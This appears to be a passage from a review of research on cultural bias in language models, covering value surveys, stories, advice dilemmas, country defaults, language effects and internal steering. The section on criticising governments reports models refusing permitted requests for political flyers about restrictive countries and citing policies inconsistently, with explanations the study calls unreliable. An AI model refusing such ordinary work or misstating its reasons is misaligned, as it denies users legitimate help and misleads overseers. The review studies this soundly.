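The study supports the claim that bias appears in many tasks. Arab items were at some disadvantage in all four tasks, although in sentiment labelling this was confined to one type of error. The evidence that bias in one task predicts bias in another is weaker, because the researchers didn't correlate the size of the bias across tasks. They couldn't have done so for every model, because some lack results for some tasks. GPT-4 wrote stories but has no gap-filling score, since OpenAI did not give access to the probabilities needed to calculate it. Many of the smaller models can fill gaps but cannot write stories.

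In the published scores for the 22 model versions tested on gap-filling, the correlation between scores in Arab and neutral contexts is 0.95, so a model's lean was stable within this task. The average score fell by only one point, from 53.8% to 52.8%, when the sentence called for an Arab item. This small drop is evidence against the view that a cultural cue brings out knowledge the model already has, at least for models released by 2023. However, *Camellia*, a later study of Asian languages, found that context made a difference.

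Even within gap filling, which of two models looks more biased can depend on the type of item tested. In Arab contexts, AceGPT, a Llama 2 model with extra Arabic training, preferred Western authors in 85% of pairs, compared with 50% for the large XLM-R model. For places of worship, AceGPT preferred the Western option in only 40% of pairs, compared with 84% for XLM-R.

### Do similar values lead to similar stories?

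Many researchers treat survey values as a guide to how a model will serve people from a given country. Bhatt and Diaz (2024), in *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models*, checked this by asking six models to write a children's story on each of 35 topics and to explain each of 345 topics, such as elections or inertia. They repeated each request for 193 nationalities, naming the reader's nationality each time. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and five small open models from the Gemma and Llama families.

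The models did adapt to nationality, since their wording differed more between nationalities than between repeated answers for the same nationality. GPT-3.5's stories for Indian children featured Raj, peacocks and temples, and its explanations of politics for German readers mentioned the Bundestag.

The researchers then asked whether countries with similar values received similar texts. They took one country at a time as an anchor and ranked the others twice, first by how much the wording of their texts overlapped with the anchor's and then by how close their surveyed values were to the anchor's. Kendall's rank correlation compares two such rankings by looking at every pair of countries. If $C$ pairs are in the same order in both rankings, $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, and there are no ties among the $n$ countries,

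$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose the anchor is Japan and there are four other countries, which make six pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two, then $\tau = (4-2)/6 \approx 0.33$. Bhatt and Diaz used a variant that also handles ties.

The correlations were weak, and their sign depended on the survey. With Hofstede's six dimensions as the measure of values, the typical correlation was slightly positive for nearly every model and task. With 249 questions from the World Values Survey, most correlations were slightly negative. The texts were the same in both cases, so the change of sign comes from the choice of survey. The correlations also did not separate Western from non-Western countries. In GPT-3.5's stories, Russia, China and Australia had positive correlations, while the United States and Canada had negative ones.

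Bhatt and Diaz conclude that a model could reproduce every country's survey values and still write poorly for its people. That warning is reasonable, but their experiment doesn't test whether a model's bias in a survey predicts its bias in stories, because they compared the models' texts with human respondents' values and never gave the models the survey. Their measure of similarity also counts shared words. Stories for two countries with nearly identical values should still contain different names, foods and places, so even an excellent writer might get a low correlation with the survey values.

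When they compared tasks on the same six models, the wording of all six varied more with nationality in stories than in explanations. Part of the difference may come from length, since the limit was 1,000 tokens for a story and 100 for an explanation.

### Interviews and metaphors

Other studies of creative writing add evidence that bias is widespread, but each covers a single task. In the interview scripts of Wan and colleagues, described earlier, the reporter sounded like an insider in more than 88% of scripts set in the United States, averaged over the five models. For Papua New Guinea, the share of scripts in which the reporter sounded like an outsider ranged from 73% to 94%. The most distinctive words included "inclusion" and "individualism" in the American scripts, and "filial", "dragon" and "lantern" in the Chinese ones. For most of the other countries, "traditional" was among the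 main topic words.

The stories about Arab characters also used more adjectives related to tradition, so similar stereotypes appear in different tasks. But the two studies tested different models, though some came from the same developers, so we can't tell whether the model that wrote the most stereotyped stories would also write the most one-sided interviews.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, tested a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and got a more uneven result. They asked it to complete sentences such as "Time is like ..." for five abstract concepts. Each prompt named the United States, Japan, China, India, Brazil or no country. They ran each combination 20 times, producing 600 metaphors, all in English. A second model converted each metaphor into a list of numbers so that the researchers could measure how far the metaphors written with no country named were from those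 for each country.

In each of 20 comparisons, they tested whether the default was closer to the American metaphors or to those of one other country. The default was closer to the American ones in six comparisons, all about time, death or freedom. It was closer to the other country's in two: Japan's for success and Brazil's for freedom. The remaining twelve, including all four about family, showed no statistically clear difference. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one clear difference would appear by chance. The tilt toward American metaphors for death is harder to attribute to chance, because three of the four comparisons about death were significant at the 0.1% level.

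Naming a country sometimes produced a cliché rather than a broader range of ideas. Seventeen of the 20 metaphors about death for India used the image of a clay pot that breaks and releases the air inside. The image has real roots in Indian philosophy, so the problem is that the model repeated it so often. With these metaphors, the model could get full marks on a test of cultural knowledge but would lose marks on a test of variety.

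### The same models in three tasks and three languages

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, come closer to testing whether scores on one task predict scores on another, because they gave the same models several tasks. They measured stereotypes about gender and occupation, so their results concern social bias rather than bias towards one culture. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok-4, in English and Chinese, and nine of them in French as well. For each of 18 occupations, the models picked a gendered word from a list, wrote a story or wrote a news item, depending on the task.

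The stereotype score for an occupation is

$$M_s = P_{\text{stereotypical}} - P_{\text{anti-stereotypical}}$$

where each $P$ is the share of outputs that gave the person that gender. If a model makes 40 of 50 nurses female and the other 10 male, the score is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. A second score, called balance, is the share of women minus the share of men, whatever the stereotype.

In English, stereotype scores were between 0.5 and 0.8 when the model picked a word, between 0.1 and 0.4 in stories, and close to zero in news. In Chinese, scores for the three tasks overlapped, and most were between 0.2 and 0.7. In French, the tasks differed mainly in gender balance. Stories had many more men than women, while the other two tasks leaned towards women.

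An analysis of variance separated the effects of language, task and model, and estimated how much the effect of changing the task depends on the language. This interaction between language and task accounted for about 28% of the variation in stereotype scores that the other factors left unexplained, and about 50% of the corresponding variation in balance scores. Someone who knew only the English scores therefore couldn't work out how much switching from stories to news would matter in Chinese.

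Some of this comes from how the study scored the texts. Many news items did not reveal the main person's gender, and the study counted these towards neither share, which pulls the score towards zero. But the interaction remained when the researchers left these items out.

Each model's own departure from the common lean ($a_m$ in the earlier notation) was much smaller than the effects of language and task. The differences between models in stereotype scores were not quite statistically significant in the main analysis ($p = 0.056$), though they were in three variations of it. Stereotypes appear in many of the combinations, but such small differences make it hard to predict a model's rank in one task from its rank in another. The published analysis also doesn't report whether the models that ranked highest in stories ranked highest in news.

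### Stated values and chosen actions

Psychologists use the term "value–action gap" for the difference between what people say they value and what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) looked for this gap in seven models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health and religion, to make 132 settings. In each setting, a model first rated its agreement with 56 values, such as loyalty or social power. In a separate task, it chose between two actions for each value, one that expressed the value and one that went against it.

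For example, on health in Nigeria, GPT-4o mini disagreed with social power as a value but then chose the action in which a person picks the family's health care provider and makes sure everyone complies.

Of the 7,392 pairs of answers from each model, between 81% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 86% (GPT-4o) matched. Much of this matching could occur by chance, because the models agreed with most values in both tasks. If a model agreed with 80% of values in each task, and its answers in one task were unrelated to its answers in the other, $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs would still match.

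The researchers therefore relied on an F1 score for disagreement, the rarer answer. GPT-4o mini did best, with scores from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 0.50 for Germany and France to 0.31 for the Philippines. In several models, the link between what the model stated and what it did was weaker for African and Asian countries than for Western ones, so a values questionnaire may be least informative about the countries where users most need a warning.

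The direction of the mismatches also differed between models. In 97% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's mismatches, the model rejected a value on the questionnaire but then chose the action that expressed it, while in 82% of Claude Sonnet 4's, it accepted the value but then chose the action against it. A correction that made GPT-3.5 Turbo's questionnaire answers predict its actions better would therefore make Claude Sonnet 4's answers predict its actions worse.

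Some mismatches may come from errors in the test. A language model wrote the actions, and when people from the relevant countries checked a sample of 90, they judged 88% correct. If about one action in eight doesn't express the intended value, those errors could explain much of a 14% mismatch.

*Knowing But Not Doing* tested ten models, five American and five Chinese, on two tasks. The models filled in a standard 40-item values questionnaire and answered 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 real dilemmas posted on Reddit. Each option in the multiple-choice questions expressed one of ten values, such as security or tradition. The two tasks gave each model two profiles of ten numbers. The average correlation between a model's two profiles was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people born in the United States.

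With only ten pairs of numbers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be clearly different from zero, so 0.32 is weak evidence for or against a link. Averaging over ten models helps little, because their answers were almost the same. In the dilemmas, the profiles of any two models had a correlation of at least 0.99, even between American and Chinese models.

That similarity fits the claim that all models share a bias, and it leaves almost no differences between models to predict. But it may not reflect cultural bias. The American participants' average profile was just as close to the models' profiles, and there was no comparison group from another country. The models and participants may have chosen the same options because those options were the most sensible advice.

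*STONIC* (2026) tested the effect of the answer format more directly. It gave 35 versions of open models the same 5,144 situations in three formats: rating an option, choosing between options and writing a free response. The models also took the 40-item questionnaire. Didenko and colleagues, who reviewed the results, report that the median rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free responses was 0.04 ($n = 14$). *STONIC* keeps a separate profile for each format because researchers should show that results transfer between formats before combining them. Didenko and colleagues also cite Kovač and colleagues, who found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their behaviour in a donation task.

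### Where prediction does seem to work

In the scenario test by Didenko and colleagues, by contrast, the 20 models ranked in a similar order across four roles, such as giving advice or judging someone else's behaviour, even though scores sometimes moved by more than 20% of the scale. Some models were far more sensitive to the role than others, by a factor of 6.5 on the personal freedom scale and 5.3 on the secular values scale. One could therefore predict roughly which models would score high in a new role, but not what their scores would be.

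These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate two kinds of correlation. A correlation across models means that the models most biased in one task also tend to be the most biased in another. A correlation within a single model means that it tends to favour the same values in different tasks.

| Study | What changes | What the correlation compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naous and colleagues | Neutral or Arab context | Models | 0.95 |
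| Didenko and colleagues | Role in a two-option scenario | Models | Better than chance on both scales |
| *Knowing But Not Doing* | Questionnaire or dilemmas | Values within a model | 0.32 |
| *STONIC* | Questionnaire or free response | Values within a model | 0.04 |

Both studies that compared models found that the models' ranking carried over from one task to another, but both kept the same answer format. A model's response tendencies, such as choosing the second option more often, could therefore have affected all its scores in the same way. The studies that changed the format found weak links between tasks, but they compared results within each model. None of the four studies tests whether models with a larger cultural lean in, say, a questionnaire also have a larger lean in stories, as the second claim requires.

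### Correlations between cultural benchmarks

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains the standard principle that tests of the same ability should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies this principle to 56 AI benchmarks by ranking models on each one and correlating the rankings for every pair. If cultural bias were one general trait, model rankings on a survey, a story task and an etiquette test should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with rankings on tests of other traits.

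*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure* (2026) provides indirect evidence about cultural tests by relating features of training datasets to the scores of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on seven measures. If all seven measured one thing, a given feature should affect them consistently. For Japanese, the main feature correlated negatively with both the easy and hard versions of CulturalBench in all three model families. But for LLM-GLOBE, a test of cultural values, the sign of the correlation varied by model and format. With fixed options the correlation was 0.34 for Llama and −0.11 for Mistral, and with open answers it was −0.18 for Llama and 0.41 for Mistral.

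This pattern is only weak evidence that bias depends on the task, because the estimates are so uncertain. Of the 21 correlations with that feature, only two had 95% intervals that excluded zero, and chance alone would produce about one. Also, some tests score distance from human answers, where a lower number is better, so opposite signs do not always mean opposite effects.

Studies often test too few models to detect a weak or moderate correlation between bias in two tasks. With 12 models, the correlation must reach about 0.58 to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and with 30 models it must reach about 0.36. Models from the same developer also share data and training methods, so 30 models may provide less information than 30 independent cases.

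General ability is the other obstacle, since stronger models tend to do better on any test with right answers. A partial correlation removes its effect. If $r_{AB}$ is the correlation between two cultural tests, and $r_{AG}$ and $r_{BG}$ are their correlations with a test of general ability, then

$$r_{AB \cdot G} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AG}\, r_{BG}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{AG}^2)(1 - r_{BG}^2)}}$$

Suppose scores on two cultural tests correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with general ability. Controlling for ability, the partial correlation is $(0.7 - 0.64)/0.36 \approx 0.17$, so most of the apparent link would come from some models being better than others at nearly everything.

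Even a strong correlation between tasks would need interpretation. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of the NormAd test of what is socially acceptable in different countries, points out that such benchmarks reduce cultural judgement to a single score or label. Two models can get the same score by making different mistakes. One might apply American etiquette everywhere, while the other might know the etiquette of some countries and guess at the rest. Only the first has a cultural lean that we would expect to see in its stories or advice too.

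## How bias changes with subject and language

The previous section mostly compared tasks, but researchers can also keep the task the same and change the subject, for instance from marriage to work, or the language of the request. If models had a general bias towards the West, their answers should lean that way on every subject.

### Advice about marriage and advice about work

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, the audit of personal advice described earlier, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one of its ten dilemmas, a newly married woman's husband expects her to give up her career. In another, an employee is certain that a manager's decision is wrong, but colleagues say to keep quiet. The prompts were in English or in the main language of one of ten countries, and nearly two-thirds named the user's country. The results cover nine languages, although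 the abstract gives the number as seven.

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, acted as judges and scored each response from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The audit averaged their scores and subtracted an anchor $w$, which is the average answer to a related WVS question in the user's country, rescaled to run from 1 to 5:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{s_{\text{Llama}} + s_{\text{DeepSeek}}}{2} - w$$

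For example, Nigeria's anchor for the dilemma about the woman's career is 2.40. If the judges scored the advice 4 and 5, the gap would be 4.5 − 2.4 = 2.1, so the advice would be more individualist than the survey answers.

The average gap was 0.76. It was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The audit's published scores and anchors give the following averages for seven of the ten countries, with small differences due to rounding.

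| Country | Score of the advice | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.85 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.16 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

The audit's text ranks India second to Nigeria, but these figures put Russia and China ahead of India. The audit also concludes that the models hold an outdated, collectivist stereotype of Japan. Yet the advice for Japan scored only 0.23 points lower than the advice for Nigeria, while the two countries' survey anchors differ by 2.06 points. About 90% of the contrast between Nigeria's gap, the largest, and Japan's reversed gap therefore comes from the survey rather than from the models' advice.

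The anchors also have problems. The audit reports rescaling each survey question between the two ends of its answer scale. But Japan's anchor is 5.00 on two questions, which would require every Japanese respondent to give the most individualist answer. More likely, the calculation stretched the scale so that the highest-scoring country landed at 5. Those two questions supply the anchors for four of the ten dilemmas. Since advice can't score above 5, Japan could not have had a positive gap on any of those four.

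Some of the survey questions also appear to be mislabeled. Question 45, the anchor for the two marriage dilemmas, is supposed to be about divorce but appears to be about greater respect for authority. Question 71, the anchor for authority, appears to be about confidence in the government. If so, many of the gaps are between the advice and opinions on a different topic.

The differences between subjects are more secure, because they partly remain when the anchors are removed. The gap was 1.85 for the woman's career, 1.78 for an arranged marriage and 1.44 for an unhappy marriage, but −0.26 for the dilemma about the manager. Adding the anchors back gives an average advice score of about 4.3 for the woman's career and 3.1 for the manager. This change in the models' advice accounts for a little over half of the difference between the gaps for those two subjects. However, a score of 3.1 is almost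 exactly balanced, so the advice about the manager was collectivist only in comparison with the anchor.

A single dilemma is also weak evidence about work in general. The employee explains that objecting openly could seriously damage their career, so advice to be careful may simply be prudent. The models also did not always defer to authority. They leaned individualist in a dilemma about questioning a doctor, which used the same anchor as the one about the manager.

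Other studies also suggest that bias depends on the subject. *CDEval* (2023) found that GPT-4 leaned collectivist on work and science but individualist on lifestyle and the arts. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) divided WVS questions into 12 domains and found that the domain influenced models' behavior most, though larger models also differed from smaller ones.

The audit used two judges and no human raters. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.575, so they often disagreed about individual responses. They were also told which country the user came from, and a judge that associates Indian advice with collectivism might score the same words lower for India. This effect can be checked for Nigeria, because some of its prompts were in English and named no country, so they happened to be identical to the American prompts. The responses scored 4.17 when the judges were told the user was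 Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the user was American, so naming the country made little difference in that case. A bias that the judges share with the models they scored would be harder to detect.

### Which country a model chooses

A model can give individualist advice without assuming its user is American. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, tested directly whether models default to particular countries. They wrote 1,320 questions that name no country, such as "What values shape family life?", and told models to choose a place themselves and answer briefly. The questions cover 66 subtopics across 11 topics, with 20 questions per subtopic. The researchers translated them into 23 other languages, for a total of 31,680 questions, and called the set CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions).

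Eight models answered every question, and GPT-4o mini then listed up to five places mentioned in each answer. The researchers checked 264 of its lists by hand, in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found that it identified the country correctly about 98% of the time.

Most answers were about a country where the language of the prompt is official. The table shows how often this happened, and how often each model mentioned Japan and the United States in other cases.

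| Model | Answers set where the language is official | Mentions of Japan | Mentions of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
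| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan led in five models and the United States in two, with a tie in Gemini. In English, where the table's last column leaves out the United States, the eight models together mentioned Japan 2,893 times and the United States 2,028 times.

Japan's lead was less general than the study's title implies. In the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, the models mentioned Japan more often than the United States in 11 languages and less often in 11. Japan's large overall lead came mostly from languages with a lot of text on the web, especially English, Chinese and Russian. The models mentioned the United States more often than Japan in Swahili, Bengali and Amharic.

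The order also changed with the topic. On geography and the economy, the United States overtook Japan. On politics and history, Japan fell to third or fourth place, while China became prominent in politics and France in history. South Korea, which rarely came up elsewhere, was third in media and entertainment. These countries are plausible well-known examples for their topics, and a model that always chose the same country would not have produced this variation.

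CROQ measures which country a model picks when it has to choose one, not whose viewpoint the answer takes. A model could describe Japanese family life as an American visitor might see it, and the answer would still count towards Japan. The instructions also force the model to choose a place, when in ordinary use it might give a general answer or ask where the user lives. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that base models spread their choices more evenly across countries than fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the preference for certain countries develops late in training.

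### What changes with the language

The language of the prompt affected which countries the models chose and how many. On average, a model mentioned 157 different countries or regions in its English answers and 38 in its Amharic answers. Answers were usually more varied in languages with more text on the web. Across the 24 languages, the number of countries or regions mentioned had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

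But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Hindi makes up 0.19% of the archive and Catalan 0.17%, yet answers in Hindi mentioned 56 places and answers in Catalan 121. A model may also follow instructions less well in a language that is rare in its training data. In Hausa, the judge could not identify a place in 31% of answers, which left fewer answers for counting countries.

Changing the language of a prompt changed the setting of the answer more reliably than it changed the advice. In the audit of personal dilemmas, prompts in a local language that named no country got advice scoring between 3.90 and 4.10 in seven of the eight languages other than English, and 3.15 in Hindi. The American prompts in English scored 4.23. A model can therefore respond to a question in Spanish by talking about Mexico and still give nearly the same personal advice it would give an English speaker,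 much as ChatGPT did for Barkin's Indonesian friend. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only model in both studies, so this comparison needs to be tested on the same models.

When prompts were in the local language, also naming the country lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. The score for Mexico fell from 4.05 to 3.52, while Germany's rose slightly, from 4.10 to 4.15. Naming a country did not always make the models more collectivist, which fits the view that they have some cultural knowledge but do not use it until a cue prompts them to.

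When the country was named in both cases, switching from English to the local language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no statistically clear change. These shifts are small, and Gemini's would not remain significant after correcting for testing three models. These results are not evidence that using a local language reliably pushes models towards local values.

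In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* reported on a much larger sample of ordinary use. It covered 309,815 conversations in 20 languages, in which users had given one of three Claude models a subjective task. Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, each response showed. The researchers then reduced the 339 values to four scales, based on which values tended to appear together. One of these scales runs from warmth to rigor.

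Claude's responses leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most towards rigor in English and Russian. The researchers controlled for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed, so the difference is not just due to people asking for different things in different languages. They give the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

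Whether this is cultural bias depends on what speakers of each language want, which the study did not measure. A warmer reply in Hindi could suit the way people talk, or it could deprive Hindi speakers of criticism that Russian speakers receive. Anthropic writes that it doesn't know how much of the variation is desirable, or which properties of the training data cause it. The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation in values, and Claude may recognise warmth more readily in some languages than in others. The study is good evidence that language affects the tone of a response, but it has no human standard against which to measure bias.

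### Too different on food, too similar on manners

A model can also be wrong about how much countries differ, without favouring any of them. *Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), tested eight models on nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. For each domain, the researchers asked each model the same question about 170 countries and recorded the probability it gave to every possible answer. They used these probabilities to build a table of how similar the model's answers were for each pair of countries.

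Two numbers summarise such a table. Effective rank measures how many distinct patterns it contains, and the spectral gap ratio measures how strongly one shared pattern dominates. Both come from the table's eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which give the strength of each independent pattern. One common way to define them is

$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SR} = \frac{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}{\lambda_1}$$

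Four imaginary countries are enough to show how the numbers behave. Suppose a similarity of 1 means identical answers and 0 means no overlap.

| Pattern among four countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap ratio | Real domain it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four give the same answers | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | House numbers |
| No two countries overlap | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 | Currency |
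| Two identical pairs with nothing in common | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | Religion |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 0.8 | Food |

Food should score high on both measures, because countries have their own dishes but share staples and ways of cooking. *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the paper, reports that all eight models instead treated food like currency, as if each country's cuisine had nothing in common with its neighbours'. The researchers suspect that models learn national dishes as a list of stereotyped labels.

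The same article describes GPT-2, one of the eight models, as treating all countries alike in every domain, so the finding about food can hold for at most seven. The human evidence is also weaker than it sounds. Eighty people from 16 world regions ranked the domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. They too put national dishes near currency, at the country-specific end, and convenience foods at the common end. This ranking measures only how much variation people expect, so it cannot confirm that they see the regional clusters the models supposedly miss.

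Larger model size did not help much. Llama 8B matched the human pattern better than Llama 70B, and two sizes of Gemma did about equally well. The researchers tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and only in English, so the results may not apply to current leading systems. The measure had some practical value. In 1,200 simulated conversations about recipes, the Llama models that scored well on it also asked better questions and suggested more suitable meals.

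On everyday norms, models make the opposite mistake and make societies look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey results from 90 societies on 150 scenarios. On average, the standard deviation between societies in GPT-5's estimates was 49% of that in the survey results. The researchers predicted in advance that three other models would also understate the differences, and all three did.

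Part of this compression may come from caution. If estimates have a correlation of $r$ with the true values, their squared error is smallest when their standard deviation is $r$ times the true one. A model with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore minimize its error by estimating differences between societies with half their real spread. Users would still see societies as more alike than they are, but the remedy would be to give the model better information about each society rather than instruct it to exaggerate the differences.

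Models also share weaknesses more on some subjects than on others. *CultureForest* (2026) ranked countries by how well each model reasoned about their norms, then compared the rankings between models. On medium-difficulty questions, the rankings were less similar for religion, family and holidays than for etiquette. On hard questions, they were similar in every category. A finding about which countries one model handles badly may therefore apply to other models on some subjects but not others.

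### Criticising governments

A study of political writing found what looks like the reverse of Western bias. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published in July 2026 by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models by asking them to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit political criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Euronews reported on the study in *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026).

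PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude, for example, would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one against Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader. Some models cited policies against criticising named leaders but did not apply them to leaders of freer countries. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

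The headline uses the word "Western", but the Board sorted countries by Freedom House's ratings of freedom, so a free country outside the West belongs with the permissive group. A study would have to compare Western and non-Western countries with similar levels of freedom to find out whether culture also matters. The pattern could instead come from caution about users' safety, from text written under censorship or from deliberate restrictions, and the Board says it cannot tell which.

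The same models' apparent bias also changed with the task. When asked for an opinion instead of a flyer, they were no more likely to refuse for one group of countries than for the other. When they answered, they more often told users to support the permissive governments, and more often told them not to protest against the restrictive ones. The reason they usually gave for not protesting was the danger to protesters, not approval of the government. The models would therefore appear to protect autocrats if judged only by their refusals, but to favour democracies if judged only by their statements of support.

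"Western bias" therefore describes some of these results much better than others. It fits the individualist advice about marriage, which three leading models from different companies gave, but it does not explain why models so often choose Japan as an example, or why they make countries' manners look too similar. On the evidence so far, a tilt towards individual choice recurs across many personal subjects, but its size changes with the subject, and the advice about a manager suggests that it can disappear or even reverse.

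## How models represent cultural context internally

In the pumpkin example from Veselovsky and colleagues, GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but green once the question mentioned Japan. It had stored both colours, so its first answer came from a default rather than a gap in its knowledge. The question comes from research on Japanese speakers learning English, who often say in English that pumpkins are green but answer orange when the question is about America.

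If one such default causes many wrong answers, researchers should be able to detect it by measuring how much naming the country improves the answers, and then by altering the model's representations directly.

### The explicit–implicit gap

Veselovsky and colleagues assembled 11,974 two-choice questions about Bangladesh, France, Russia, Turkey and the United States. Some ask the model to guess the user's name or home city, for instance between Chicago and Istanbul. OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote others, on food, drink, customs and laws. The rest come from CulturalBench, with the country names removed. The researchers define the *explicit–implicit gap* as

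$$\text{gap} = P(y \mid c \circ q) - P(y' \mid q')$$

Here $q$ is the question in English, $c \circ q$ is the same question preceded by a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", and $q'$ is the question translated into the country's language, with no country named. The local answer is $y$ in English and $y'$ in translation. If a model gives the local answer 80% of the time when the prompt includes the added sentence, and 50% of the time when only the language indicates the country, the gap is 30 points.

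Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, had a gap of 35 points, and the larger 27B version had a gap of 22. The gap also shrank with size in Llama 3.1, from 37 points for the 8B model to 20 for the 70B model. The largest gap was 68 points, for the multilingual model Aya-8B in Bengali. When the researchers added a hint by putting one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the question, the gap fell sharply in every model and language.

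Part of the gap has little to do with culture. A model that is given "I live in Turkey" needs only geography to choose Istanbul over Chicago, and Gemma 2 9B answered every question of this kind correctly. When the prompt didn't mention the country, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about the user's city and 32% of those about the user's name. Declining to guess where a stranger lives is reasonable, but it counts as a failure when only the local option earns credit.

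The formula also compares prompts that differ in two ways, because one is in English and names the country, while the other is in the local language and doesn't. A model that reads Bengali poorly will have a large gap however well it uses cultural cues, which may explain some of Aya's 68 points. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects by also asking questions that need no local knowledge, in both languages. The difference between languages on those questions reflects language skill alone, and subtracting it leaves the effect of language on access to cultural knowledge. Across roughly 80 models, English had the advantage on the general questions, but after the subtraction, the local language nearly always had the advantage on questions about its own region.

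A large gap also doesn't mean that the model defaults to American answers. When a question in English named no country, Gemma 2 9B chose the American option about 60% of the time, compared with 90% when the user claimed to live in the United States. In the other four languages, it chose the local option between 55% and 62% of the time. Random choice would give 50%, so the model may often have had no firm default. These averages could also combine a strong American lean on some questions with a strong local lean on others.

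### Copying a representation between prompts

*Activation patching* copies an internal state from one run of a model into another to see what it changes. Veselovsky and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B an English prompt that asked for a common name and offered (1) George and (2) Sergey. The model would normally answer 1. They also gave it the same prompt in Russian, with the options labelled A and B. They saved the last token's representation after layer $j$ of the Russian run (the source) and wrote it over the matching representation in the English run (the target):

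$$h^{(j)}(x_{\text{target}}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}(x_{\text{source}})$$

The remaining layers then ran as usual, and the researchers repeated this for each layer.

The labels show what the patch did. If the model still answers 1, the patch had no effect. If it answers B, it has copied the answer to the Russian prompt. If it answers 2, it is still answering the English prompt but has switched to the Russian name.

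Patching an early layer had little effect, because later layers read the English prompt again and overwrote the change. Patching a late layer produced the answer to the Russian prompt. In between, the probability of the local name under its English label jumped at layer 23 and fell at layer 30, out of 42. The effect appeared at the same layers but was stronger when the saved representation came from a prompt that named the country. Naming a country and writing in its language therefore seem to act at the same depth, with language having the weaker effect.

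This experiment can't show what the copied state represents. Both prompts contain the same question, so if the options were also in the same order, the state might represent "the second option" or "Sergey" rather than "Russia".

### Steering with an average difference

A *steering vector* is better suited to that problem, because it averages over many questions with different answers. Veselovsky and colleagues collected a set of prompts $D^+$ that name the country and a set $D^-$ of the same prompts without it. The vector for layer $j$ is the difference between the average representations of the last token:

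$$v^{(j)} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} h^{(j)}(x) - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} h^{(j)}(x)$$

They then added it to the model's representation while it answered a prompt that named no country:

$$\tilde{h}^{(j)}(x) = h^{(j)}(x) + \alpha v^{(j)}$$

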